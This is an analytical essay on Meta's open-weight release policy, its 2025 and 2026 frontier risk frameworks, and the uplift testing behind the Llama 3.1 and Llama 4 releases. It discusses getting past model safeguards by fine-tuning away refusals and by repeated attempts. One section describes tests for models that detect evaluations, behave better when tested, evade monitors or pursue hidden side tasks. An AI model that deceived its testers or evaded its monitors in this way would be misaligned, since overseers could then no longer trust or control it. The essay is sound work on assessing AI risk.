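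According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers relied on these results when they concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High. The decision was reasonable, though the tests can't rule out that an attacker would do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that more elaborate tools might have improved the scores. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

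Written tests are also a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory. In a 2025 experiment by Active Site, language models failed to make novices noticeably better at lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This was a simpler problem than the one in a common explanation, that lab work depends on skills people learn only by practice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a reassuring result from 2025 can't justify releasing a newer model without testing it again.

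### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to the High level, and whether releasing it would add much to what other open models could already do in biology. The second question concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow.

A month before Zuckerberg's interview, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a method for assessing marginal risk. Assessors should specify the threat, work out how much risk and defence exist without open models, then estimate what open weights add. Kapoor and colleagues found too little research at the time to do this properly for cyberattacks or bioweapons.

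A marginal test and an absolute test can produce opposite results for the same model. In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory task, and developers release five open models one after another.

| Best tool available | Novices who succeed | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 | – |
| Model A | 19 | 9 |
| Model B | 28 | 9 |
| Model C | 37 | 9 |
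| Model D | 46 | 9 |
| Model E | 55 | 9 |

A marginal rule might allow any model that adds no more than 10 successes to what the best open model already allows. Model E passes, as did all the others. An absolute rule might forbid a model if more than 50 novices succeed with it, and Model E fails. Model E adds 45 successes compared with a search engine, even though no single release added more than 10.

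The marginal rule has a good argument behind it. If Meta withheld Model E, 46 novices would still succeed with Model D, and everybody would lose whatever good Model E could do. But every developer can argue this way about every model, and each release then helps justify the next. Nine more successes may also be far too many if a single one could start an epidemic. Wallace and colleagues, whose own results showed a small marginal risk, warned that a series of open releases with small marginal risks could add up to a high level of danger, and advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

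The choice of comparison can also bias the result. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, assuming that attackers could get around o3's safeguards. A developer who uses such a comparison to justify a release is assuming that the closed model's safeguards provide no protection. On the other hand, the researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

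### What "not able to mitigate" has to mean

A mitigation for open weights has to keep working after Meta has lost control of the model. Meta can still count refusals as a mitigation for casual misuse. For harms that a single determined person could cause, it should count only gaps in the model's knowledge that are hard to fill and defences outside the model, such as vaccines or DNA screening. A harm is beyond mitigation if a plausible attacker could get substantial help in causing it by retraining the model and connecting it to search tools, and those outside defences wouldn't contain it. Meta would have to specify the attacker, because a filter that defeats someone with $100 and no data may not slow down a well-funded laboratory. The same reasoning supports Tse and colleagues' recommendation to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

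Patel's smallpox model would fail this test. It would already contain the knowledge, retraining could remove its refusals, and other people's access to the model wouldn't protect them from the disease. A model that was very good at finding security holes would be a harder case, because giving it to defenders first might do more good than keeping it closed.

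## Did Meta turn the condition into written thresholds?

Patel asked Zuckerberg for a list of findings that would rule out a release, but he had none. A month later, in May 2024, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge by AI developers. On 3 February 2025 it published a Frontier AI Framework in line with that pledge. Meta (2025) described three levels of risk and what it would do with a model at each. In April 2026 it replaced this framework with a longer one that has different tests and milder labels.

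### The framework of February 2025

The 2025 framework covered only catastrophes that could result from hacking or from chemical and biological weapons. Meta left most of the content risks that Zuckerberg had focused on in the interview to its other policies. It started with the outcomes it wanted to prevent and worked backwards to what it called threat scenarios, chains of events that could lead to those outcomes. In one scenario, a small group of people with low or moderate skill carries out complex laboratory protocols. Meta listed interpreting scientific images among the abilities that would make this possible, which is close to Patel's smallpox example.

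A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. Meta labelled this level "Stop development". A model was high-risk if it gave significant uplift, meaning it made people much better at the tasks a scenario required, but did not enable any scenario outright. Meta labelled this one "Do not release". Anything less was moderate, and Meta could release it.

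Under Meta's definition, a model uniquely enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If Meta and a competitor each had a model that could guide a novice to a biological weapon, neither model would meet this definition, because the novice could use the other. A company whose models were slightly behind the best closed ones, as Meta's were in 2024, could therefore expect never to reach the critical level.

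If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would pause development and look for further obstacles between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, and the rating could then drop to high. This is somewhat reasonable, since a group that can make a pathogen may still be unable to spread it. But the process allowed Meta to make the test harder after a model had met it.

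Meta gave no numbers for any level, because it thought the science of evaluation could not yet support them. Instead, experts would deliberate and senior managers would approve the final assessment. This process was more formal than Zuckerberg's "we feel", but it still relied on Meta's own judgement.

### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, has the same three levels, with new tests and new labels.

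| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Stop development" | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario: "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
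| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift: "Release" | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario: "Deploy" |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a "material factor" in that outcome. This test is much easier to meet than unique enablement, and both models in the example above would meet it. At the high risk level, the change is smaller than Meta's change log suggests, because the 2025 test was already significant uplift, and a model that gives significant uplift is presumably a material factor.

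Meta also made some of the scenarios easier to reach. In 2025, its main hacking scenario was a fully automated break-in to a network with the best available protection. The 2026 scenario requires only that the model contribute substantially to breaking into a network with typical protection.

Another change partly addresses the problem of marginal risk. Under both frameworks, Meta considers only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could bring about at the same scale or cost with existing tools. In 2025, existing tools could include other companies' AI models, so once one of those models made an outcome possible, Meta could have argued that the outcome was no longer new and dropped it. The 2026 definition excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison. In the previous section's invented series of five models, Model E would therefore be compared with a search engine, a difference of 45 successes,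 instead of with Model D, a difference of nine. But Meta still defines an uplift study as one in which the control group may use existing AI models, and a study of Model E on those terms would find a difference of only nine.

Meta also widened the range of models it has to rate. In 2025 it defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, although in another passage it included models that match them. Under the narrower definition, a Llama model just behind OpenAI's best would not have needed a rating. The 2026 definition includes any new model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in one of the risk areas, and any model that took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This partly settles what a "qualitative change" is measured against, since an advance over Meta's own last model is now enough to require an assessment.

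### How much softer are the consequences?

Meta's 2025 and 2026 rules both bar the release of a model that remains high-risk after mitigation, although the 2026 label, "Deploy with mitigations", sounds far more permissive than the 2025 label, "Do not release". In 2025, Meta was supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which it could presumably release the model. In 2026, Meta may deploy a high-risk model only if it has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

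Meta's internal restrictions have loosened more. Under the 2025 framework, only a core research team could access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts could access a critical one. Now Meta promises "heightened access controls" for both, without limiting access to any particular group. Meta also used to say it would stop developing a critical model until it had found adequate mitigations. Now it says it will continue if it has completed its risk assessments and its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The condition for continuing is much the same, but Meta now presents continuing as the default.

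As written, the 2026 framework is probably stricter about publishing weights, because more models will reach the high level and the requirement for releasing them is no weaker. How strict it is in practice depends heavily on how readily Meta concludes that its safeguards have worked.

Neither framework obliges Meta to release anything. In 2025, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. It dropped that sentence from the 2026 framework, where it notes that its final deployment decisions may consider factors outside the framework. Zuckerberg's commercial condition could be one of them. Both frameworks also have a section on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, so Meta could consider his argument that withholding a model can do harm too.

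### The 2024 condition inside the framework

In the interview, Zuckerberg said the question was what Meta would not be able to mitigate. Both frameworks use nearly the same idea at the critical level, where the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". The deployment context matters because whether a risk can be mitigated can depend on whether people use the model in Meta's own apps or download it.

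If Meta cannot mitigate a risk in an open release, it cannot reduce that risk to moderate, so its own rules bar it from publishing the weights, even under the milder label. It could still propose and assess a different form of deployment, such as offering the model through WhatsApp with filters. These rules match the safety condition Zuckerberg described, but they also require the closed product to pass.

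Meta also extended the critical level to models that bring new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot estimate. This is the nearest Meta has come to defining a "qualitative change". It is sensible, since an unfamiliar ability is most worrying when nobody can tell how much harm it might do. However, it applies only if the model would also uniquely enable a scenario. In 2026 Meta removed the sentence about a scenario not occurring without this particular model, but a model must still be an "essential controlling factor" in the outcome.

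In practice, the high level therefore matters more for open weights than the critical level. If a model is one of several that could help with a biological weapon, it may never be critical, but it would be high-risk, and Meta could not publish it without a mitigation that still works after release.

### From a rating to a release

The 2026 procedure begins before a model is finished. Meta uses a group of comparable models, its own and other companies', to predict what the new one will be able to do. During training, it checks the new model against those predictions and against the abilities its threat scenarios require. If a result is surprising, Meta runs more tests.

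Meta then rates the model's pre-mitigation risk, usually by testing a version without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign one of the three levels. Staff add the mitigations that the level requires and try to defeat them with jailbreaks and other attacks. Finally, they estimate the remaining, or residual, risk, usually by working through the threat scenarios again with the safeguards in place.

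The same two officers can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the deployment. Meta is inconsistent about whose approval a model needs. One passage lets either officer approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer is Alexandr Wang, who also heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that makes the Muse models. Naming the people responsible is an improvement on the unnamed "leadership team" of 2025, but the person who most wants a model to succeed also has the main say in judging how dangerous it is.

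Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" on each frontier model it releases, whether open or closed. The report should include the risk rating, the test results and the reasons for the release decision, although Meta may redact trade secrets. If Meta later publishes the weights of a model it first released as closed, it must update the report. These reports could make a breach of the safety condition much easier to detect, because outsiders would see Meta's own judgement of the risk. The promise covers only models that Meta releases, so outsiders won't learn from these reports why Meta withheld a model.

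### Testing for attackers who can retrain the model

Meta's procedure now accounts for Patel's objection that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it will first give the model extra training in the dangerous field, which it calls "domain-specific capability training", to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It may also train the model to stop refusing. When Meta judges whether the mitigations are strong enough, it will assume that attackers can change the model's behaviour by training it further. It makes the same assumption for a closed model if customers can fine-tune it.

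OpenAI's researchers did much the same to gpt-oss before its release. Meta's 2025 framework had nothing so specific. Meta promised to account for tools and software that attackers might add to a model, but did not mention retraining. The framework's examples of mitigations included filters against misuse, screening for people under sanctions and blocking users by location, all of which depend on Meta hosting the model.

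Meta does not say how strong an attacker it will imitate. It says it may consider the cost of an attack and whether the attacker could get computers, restricted materials or a laboratory, but it sets no budget, amount of data or length of training. The OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Meta could assume one with a few thousand dollars, still follow its framework, and get a much more reassuring answer. The promise is valuable mainly if the preparedness reports describe the attack in enough detail for others to judge it.

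### Ten attempts at a hacking challenge

Meta has adopted a numerical threshold for hacking. It gives the model "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and measures the chance that the model solves each one at least once in ten attempts. Simple challenges involve a single target with few defences. If the model scores below 75% in every category of simple challenge, Meta concludes that its hacking risk is moderate or lower and does not test it on realistic attacks.

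A model can reach 75% while failing most of the time. Suppose that all the challenges in a category are equally hard, and that each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p. The chance of failing ten times in a row is (1 − p)^10, so the model reaches the gate when

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

This gives p ≈ 0.13, so a model that fails about 87 of every 100 attempts would still reach the 75% gate. Real challenges vary in difficulty, though. A model that always solved three quarters of them and never solved the rest would also score 75%, but it would succeed in 75% of its attempts. A score of 75% is therefore compatible with an average success rate anywhere from 13% to 75%.

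A fairly weak model can reach the gate, which is good because the only consequence is more testing. Meta provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it in that form until the harder tests are finished. In one of these, the model must get through a simulated corporate network of several machines without setting off an alarm. Completing one such challenge within ten attempts is enough for a high rating. Meta calls the standard "reliable and consistent success". That phrase does not fit one success in ten attempts well, but the example itself is suitably cautious. Another example of a result that meets the standard is working code for an AI agent that exploits a critical security hole in popular software.

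A model that scores 74%, just below the gate, could pass easily with more attempts. On the same assumption of equal difficulty, it succeeds in about 12.6% of its attempts, so with 50 attempts at a challenge instead of ten, it would succeed 99.9% of the time. Someone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as their computer allows, with nobody watching. Solving simple challenges is not dangerous in itself, and Meta is probably right that a model that struggles with them will do badly against a defended network. Meta also applies the gate to a fine-tuned version of the model when it plans an open release. Still, a limit of ten attempts makes more sense for a service that can restrict its users than for weights that anyone can download and keep.

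### How many dangerous answers are acceptable?

Meta's example for biology is a minimum rate of safe responses on BioTIER, a SecureBio test made up of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Before deploying a model it has rated above moderate, Meta wants at least 80% of responses to be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks on the safeguards.

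Out of 100 dangerous requests, the model may give unsafe answers to 20 without any attack and to 60 under attack. These are high rates for a model that Meta believes could contribute to a biological catastrophe without its safeguards. The 40% figure is also ambiguous. It could mean that 40 requests get safe answers whatever attack the testers try, or that 40 get safe answers under each attack taken separately. In the second case, two attacks that each get unsafe answers to 60 requests could together get unsafe answers to all 100.

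Although Meta calls these numbers illustrative and says it may demand more where the risk is greater, a 60% failure rate is hard to reconcile with the "reliable refusal" it says it requires. The best defence of the numbers is that a weapon takes more than one answer, but that defence is weaker if the attacker can ask again. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers and has a 60% chance of getting each. With one try per question, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. With three independent tries per question, the chance of getting each answer rises to 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%, and the chance of getting all ten rises to about 52%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a question once may well refuse it again, and the company running a closed model might notice the repeated requests and close the account.

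For an open-weight model, these percentages are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The mitigations that Meta lists for biology are safety training and systems that block dangerous answers, and neither would stop someone who has the weights. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post introducing the new framework, lists filtering of the training data among the company's protections. Filtering lasts longer than refusal training. If Meta applied its framework consistently, it would not treat refusals, however good, as sufficient reason to publish the weights of a model with a high biological rating.

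### Models that deceive their testers

In 2026, under the heading of loss of control, Meta also added the kind of case Patel had raised when he asked about a lying model. Meta wants to know whether a model can recognise a test and behave better in it than it would in use, and whether it can disable or evade the systems that monitor it.

It starts with simple checks of whether the model can reliably complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can pursue a hidden side task while doing its main job well. A model that passes either check goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta.

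Meta also sets example limits on how models tend to behave. Once a model has the abilities that the simple checks test, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on Agent Misalignment, a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents. Both limits are lenient, although better than having none.

Meta thinks a loss of control is about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with one it releases. If so, withholding the weights would do little to prevent it. To reduce this risk, Meta needs the limits on development that the framework adds to Zuckerberg's condition.

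### Meta's reasons for the new version

Meta published its case for the new framework on 8 April 2026, together with a safety report on its closed model Muse Spark. Meta called the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" and said it covered more kinds of risk, strengthened its deployment decisions and added public reports. It also said the same standards applied to open models, closed models and models available through an API.

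Much of this is fair. The framework has more specific tests and named people in charge, and it covers a wider range of risks. But the post does not mention that Meta had dropped "Do not release" and "Stop development", or explain why. In the framework, Meta promises to justify its modifications in a change log. The log records the new labels and states that every level now permits Meta to proceed with sufficient mitigations, but Meta gives no reason there for the change.

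Meta may have changed the labels because the new ones suit a company that hosts its own models. If Meta can filter requests and withdraw a model after release, it can realistically deploy a high-risk model with mitigations. The old label better described what usually has to happen with open weights. Meta did not explain the change, so this is a guess about its motives.

### The board's new role

Under the April framework, Meta's employees can report breaches confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. All reports eventually go to Meta's internal governance staff, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee who believes one of those officers approved a dangerous model would therefore be reporting it partly to that officer. Meta's board of directors had only a general role, overseeing the company's product and regulatory compliance.

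Zuckerberg announced a larger role for Meta's independent board on 10 August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay on the company's plans for AI. Meta was giving the board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He argued that no one, including him, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He wrote that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies had extensive authority over releases, encouraged those companies to adopt similar structures, and thought an industry-wide version would help.

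This is a real change from 2024, when he left Meta's management as the only judge of its own releases. If the directors take the job seriously, managers can no longer loosen the criteria on their own. But Zuckerberg does not give the board a veto over individual releases in his essay, and Axios reported none. He also does not say whether the review must take place before the weights are public, and a review after that would come too late to withhold them.

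The board also has limited independence from Zuckerberg. He acknowledged in the essay that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", and a founder with that much control can replace directors who oppose him. The directors could still make it embarrassing for him to overrule them, particularly if they published their findings, but he did not promise that they would publish them.

By October 2026 Meta was using another name for its rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model had met the framework's thresholds. The announcement does not list those thresholds, explain how they differ from April's or mention the board. It therefore does not establish that the 75% gate or the BioTIER percentages carried over unchanged, or that the directors approved whatever replaced them.

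## Did Llama 3.1 come near the condition?

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, three months after the interview and more than six months before the company had a written framework. Its largest version was the 405-billion-parameter model that Zuckerberg had told Patel was still in training. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) called it the first frontier-level open source model, so it was the first real test of his condition.

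### A model slightly behind the best

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train the 405B model, almost 50 times as many as it used for the largest Llama 2 model. In the benchmark results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the 405B model mostly scored above GPT-4 and a little below the newest closed models of that summer, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test (% correct) | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
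|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |

Early users had a similar impression. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* and concluded that Llama 3.1 405B was probably the best open-weight model of its size but not as good in practice as GPT-4o or Claude.

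It is hard to find a qualitative change in Llama 3.1 405B, whichever model one compares it with. The 70B version scored 83.6 on MMLU, so the 405B was only a modest improvement on it. Closed models could already do nearly everything the 405B could. The 405B beat every other model Meta tested at exploiting flaws in very small programs, averaging 0.49 against 0.40 for GPT-4 Turbo, but Meta's researchers described this as incremental progress.

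The bigger change was in who could control a model this good. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said in comments Mowshowitz quoted that most attackers he knew of had used GPT-4 because they wanted the better model. He thought the 405B might be the first open-weight model they would prefer. That matters for whether the release was responsible, but Zuckerberg's condition was about a change in what the model could do.

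### The hacking study

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 3.1 405B made people better at breaking into computers. The participants were 62 Meta employees. Half had serious hacking experience, and the other half, whom the researchers called novices, were technical staff without it. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different one with a search engine and Llama. The researchers counted how many of four phases each person completed: scanning the target, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control.

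The novices completed 32 of a possible 124 phases without Llama and 39 of 124 with it, an increase of 22%. No novice gained full control of a machine. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant. The p-value for the novices was 0.34, which means that if Llama had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

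This doesn't show that Llama had no effect. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that they had fewer participants than they wanted and could detect only large effects, though they didn't say how large. A standard formula for this kind of test gives a rough idea. With 71 completed phases in total, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if Llama made novices complete phases about 1.9 times as fast. If it made them 50% faster, the researchers would more likely than not have missed it. (The formula treats the phases as independent, which they weren't, since the same people completed many of them.)

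Another problem is that everyone used Llama in the second hour, although the researchers randomly varied which machine came first. The novices may have done better in the second hour because they had just practised. But some participants may have been short of time by then, and one reported waiting for Llama to finish long answers for the benefit of the observers. So even a significant difference would have been hard to attribute to the model. Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible in the main text, but they are more accurate in the appendix, where they write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about what caused the novices' improvement.

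The setting also differed from a real attack. Both machines were among the easiest on Hack The Box, the training site that supplied them. Participants had to copy text between Llama and their own terminal, and they had only an hour, while a criminal can spend weeks on a target. A model might help more with harder targets or over a longer time, or it might fail.

In a separate test, Wan and colleagues let the 405B attack a Windows server by itself. They ran it 23 times, with up to 100 rounds of commands per run, and gave it a short list of leaked passwords that included a real one. It was good at finding the services running on the network, but all its attempts to exploit them failed. They used a simple set-up without advanced prompting or specialised tools, and noted that Google researchers had improved results on an earlier version of their benchmark by up to 20 times with better software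 around the model. Someone with better tools might therefore have got more out of the 405B than Meta did.

### The weapons study

In its other study, Meta tested whether Llama helped people plan a chemical or biological attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for obtaining, producing, weaponizing and delivering an agent. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams could use the internet. The other teams could also use Llama, which Meta had connected to web search, programming tools and hundreds of scientific papers.

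Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, chance of success and ability to avoid detection. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either the 70B or the 405B model, or for either chemical or biological scenarios. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger from chemical and biological weapons.

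This design was in some ways better than the hacking study's. It had separate control teams, so improvement from practice could not be mistaken for help from Llama, and the model had useful tools. Comparison with the internet was also a stricter test than comparison with existing AI models.

Meta didn't publish the number of teams, their scores or the size of any difference between the groups. It said that a preliminary study and a power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs) had shown its sample to be large enough, but it didn't say how large an effect the sample was meant to detect. Smaller effects need larger samples. With 15 teams in each group, for example, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average team above roughly 84% of the unaided ones. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations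 equally reliably would take about 100 teams in each group. Meta's separate results for each model and type of weapon are weaker still, because each uses only some of the teams.

Other studies had similar results but did give their sample sizes. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists one with 45 participants and another, by OpenAI, with 100, neither of which found statistically significant uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, recommends that developers make clear what their uplift studies do and don't have the statistical power to show, especially when the sample is small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger trial, with 527 teams.

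A developer can publish its sample size and still draw too strong a conclusion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a biological trial with 20 participants, a significant outlier and no statistically significant result, then concludes that neither of the models it compared offers material uplift. Readers can at least see how little data the conclusion depends on.

### Which version did the testers use?

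Patel had said in the interview that Llama 3's evaluators could not fine-tune it, and that he hoped this would change with future models. Three months later, Meta still did not report giving testers a version fine-tuned for hacking or weapons work. Wan and colleagues wrote that future evaluations could fine-tune models for a specific risk.

Removing a model's refusals is a smaller step, and Meta took it in some tests. Wan and colleagues simulated phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) with a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the usual safety training. In the hacking study, they gave participants an "unmoderated" 405B. They didn't define the word, which could mean that the model had no refusal training or only that it had no filters around it. Either way, participants were not using the most heavily protected version.

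This partly answers a criticism in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published three days after the release. The group thought Meta had tested only the safest version for catastrophic risks, and compared this to running a closed-source safety test on an open-source system. The group was wrong about the phishing test and probably about the hacking study. But the criticism still applies to chemical and biological weapons, because Meta didn't say whether the version of Llama the teams used would refuse dangerous requests. If it did refuse them, the study measured the refusals as well as the model's knowledge.

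It was possible to test models without refusals in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an Anthropic trial from that year, with 30 experts, that included a helpful-only version of Claude 3. Anthropic did not release the model's weights, so it needed such a test less than Meta did.

### Was the model safe, or were the tests too weak?

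Mowshowitz put the chance that Llama 3.1 405B was safe enough at over 99%, but he based this on what people already knew about GPT-4-level models, not on Meta's tests. He expected that if Meta kept releasing stronger models, tests like these would very likely fail to identify the first dangerous one.

The evidence that the model was safe enough is good. People had been using closed models of similar ability for months, often with jailbreaks, without any known catastrophe. In Active Site's 2025 experiment, even models newer than the 405B failed to help novices. Small studies can also detect large effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists a 2026 study in which 57 novices became about four times as accurate on biology tasks when they used newer models. If Llama had helped Meta's teams that much, a study of moderate size should have detected it, although writing an attack plan is a different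 task.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is the most serious later evidence on the other side. It reports that Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave accurate instructions when questioned about developing biological weapons. It argues that many safety assessments put too much trust in tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. As a counterexample, it discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded at complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

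This should lower confidence in Meta's conclusion somewhat, but it doesn't overturn it. The RAND researchers had no control group, so they didn't measure how much more a model helped people than the internet did. They also knew what to ask, which a novice might not. And since the two closed models gave accurate instructions too, withholding Llama would not have kept such instructions from someone who could get past the closed models' safeguards. But OpenAI and Anthropic could still repair or withdraw their models.

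Joshua Saxe, one of the researchers behind the hacking study, defended Meta's testing at the time. He told Ladish that he respected his concerns, but that Meta had shown its work by publishing its security tests and a paper about them. That is a fair reply about hacking, since others can run most of those tests themselves and the paper clearly describes its limits. But it is a poor defense of the biological weapons testing. Meta had good reason to keep the attack plans secret, but it could have published the number of teams without helping anyone make a weapon.

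### The four questions

Meta released the 405B in the most open form available. It published the weights of the finished assistant and of the base model, which had not been through post-training, and offered the assistant in WhatsApp and on its website in the United States. It held back experimental versions that could handle images, video and speech, saying they were still under development.

Nobody showed before the release that the model had a capability that was both new and dangerous. Meta's tests make a very large uplift in hacking unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a moderate one. Without the missing figures, readers cannot judge how large an effect the weapons study could have missed.

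Meta could not have mitigated a serious danger in a model released this way. Ladish said Palisade could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50, and people who downloaded the base 405B didn't need to do that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes removing adult sites, personal information and sites Meta rated as harmful from the training text, but it doesn't mention removing biology that could help with weapons. Users could also leave out the filters Meta recommended. The case for release therefore depended almost entirely on the model not being capable enough to do great harm.

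In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1 405B in hacking or in chemical and biological attacks, and gave this as its safety reason for releasing the model. Meta also had other reasons, including the hope that developers would build on the model, and Zuckerberg published a letter the same day in favour of open source AI. Mowshowitz saw no strong link between the evidence that the model was safe and Meta's decision to release it. He may be right, but the public evidence can't settle this because Meta never said what test result would have made it withhold the weights.

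## Why was Llama 4 released and its largest model, Behemoth, withheld?

Meta published its first Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, so Llama 4 was the first generation that it could judge against written thresholds. On 5 April, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. It also announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it never released.

### Two students and their teacher

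All three models use a design called mixture of experts, which was new to the Llama family. Some layers of such a model contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component chooses which of them will process each token. In Maverick, every token goes to one shared expert and one of 128 others, so the model uses only 17 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time. This makes it cheaper to run, although the computer must still hold all 400 billion in memory. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives these sizes:

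| | Scout | Maverick | Behemoth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 109 billion | 400 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Weights used per token | 17 billion | 17 billion | 288 billion |
| Experts | 16 | 128 | 16 |
| Status on 5 April 2025 | released | released | still in training |

Meta used Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller models, a technique called distillation. The software compares the student's prediction with the teacher's as well as with the word that actually comes next. The teacher's prediction contains more information than that word alone. If the next word is "sofa", a good teacher might give "sofa" a probability of 40%, "chair" 30% and "volcano" almost nothing, and the student learns from all of these figures. Meta said this had substantially improved Maverick. Some of Behemoth's abilities therefore reached the public through Maverick.

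Scout and Maverick took fairly little compute to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), the model card for both released models, lists about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. That implies roughly 4 × 10^24 operations for Scout and 2 × 10^24 for Maverick, excluding the compute used to run the teacher model. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25. If Meta trained Behemoth on the 30 trillion tokens mentioned in the announcement, it needed about 5 × 10^25 operations, making it the only one of the three that took more compute to train than the 405B.

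### What Meta published about safety

Meta put its findings on catastrophic risks in the model card. For hacking, its staff identified the abilities an attacker would need, built challenges to test for them, and tried these on Llama 4 and comparable models. They concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Meta did not publish scores, describe the challenges, or name the other models.

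In Llama 4's model card, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether the model could meaningfully increase what malicious people could do with chemical and biological weapons, but it did not report the results. The passage on these weapons is less than a third as long as the card's sample instructions for making the model a good conversationalist.

Meta did not name its framework in the card or the announcement, although the passage on hacking uses some of the same vocabulary, such as "threat scenario". It also didn't give the models a risk level, and readers can't work one out from its conclusion about hacking. Meta concluded that the models would not enable a catastrophe, but under its 2025 rules a model was already high-risk if it gave significant uplift. Meta presumably thought the models gave no such uplift, since it released them, but the rating was supposed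 to justify the release.

Meta may have thought the framework did not apply because neither model was at the frontier. When Zuckerberg spoke to Patel again that month, he said Behemoth would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier", which implies that Scout and Maverick were not. But Meta had called Llama 3.1 405B frontier-level nine months earlier, so it wasn't using the word consistently.

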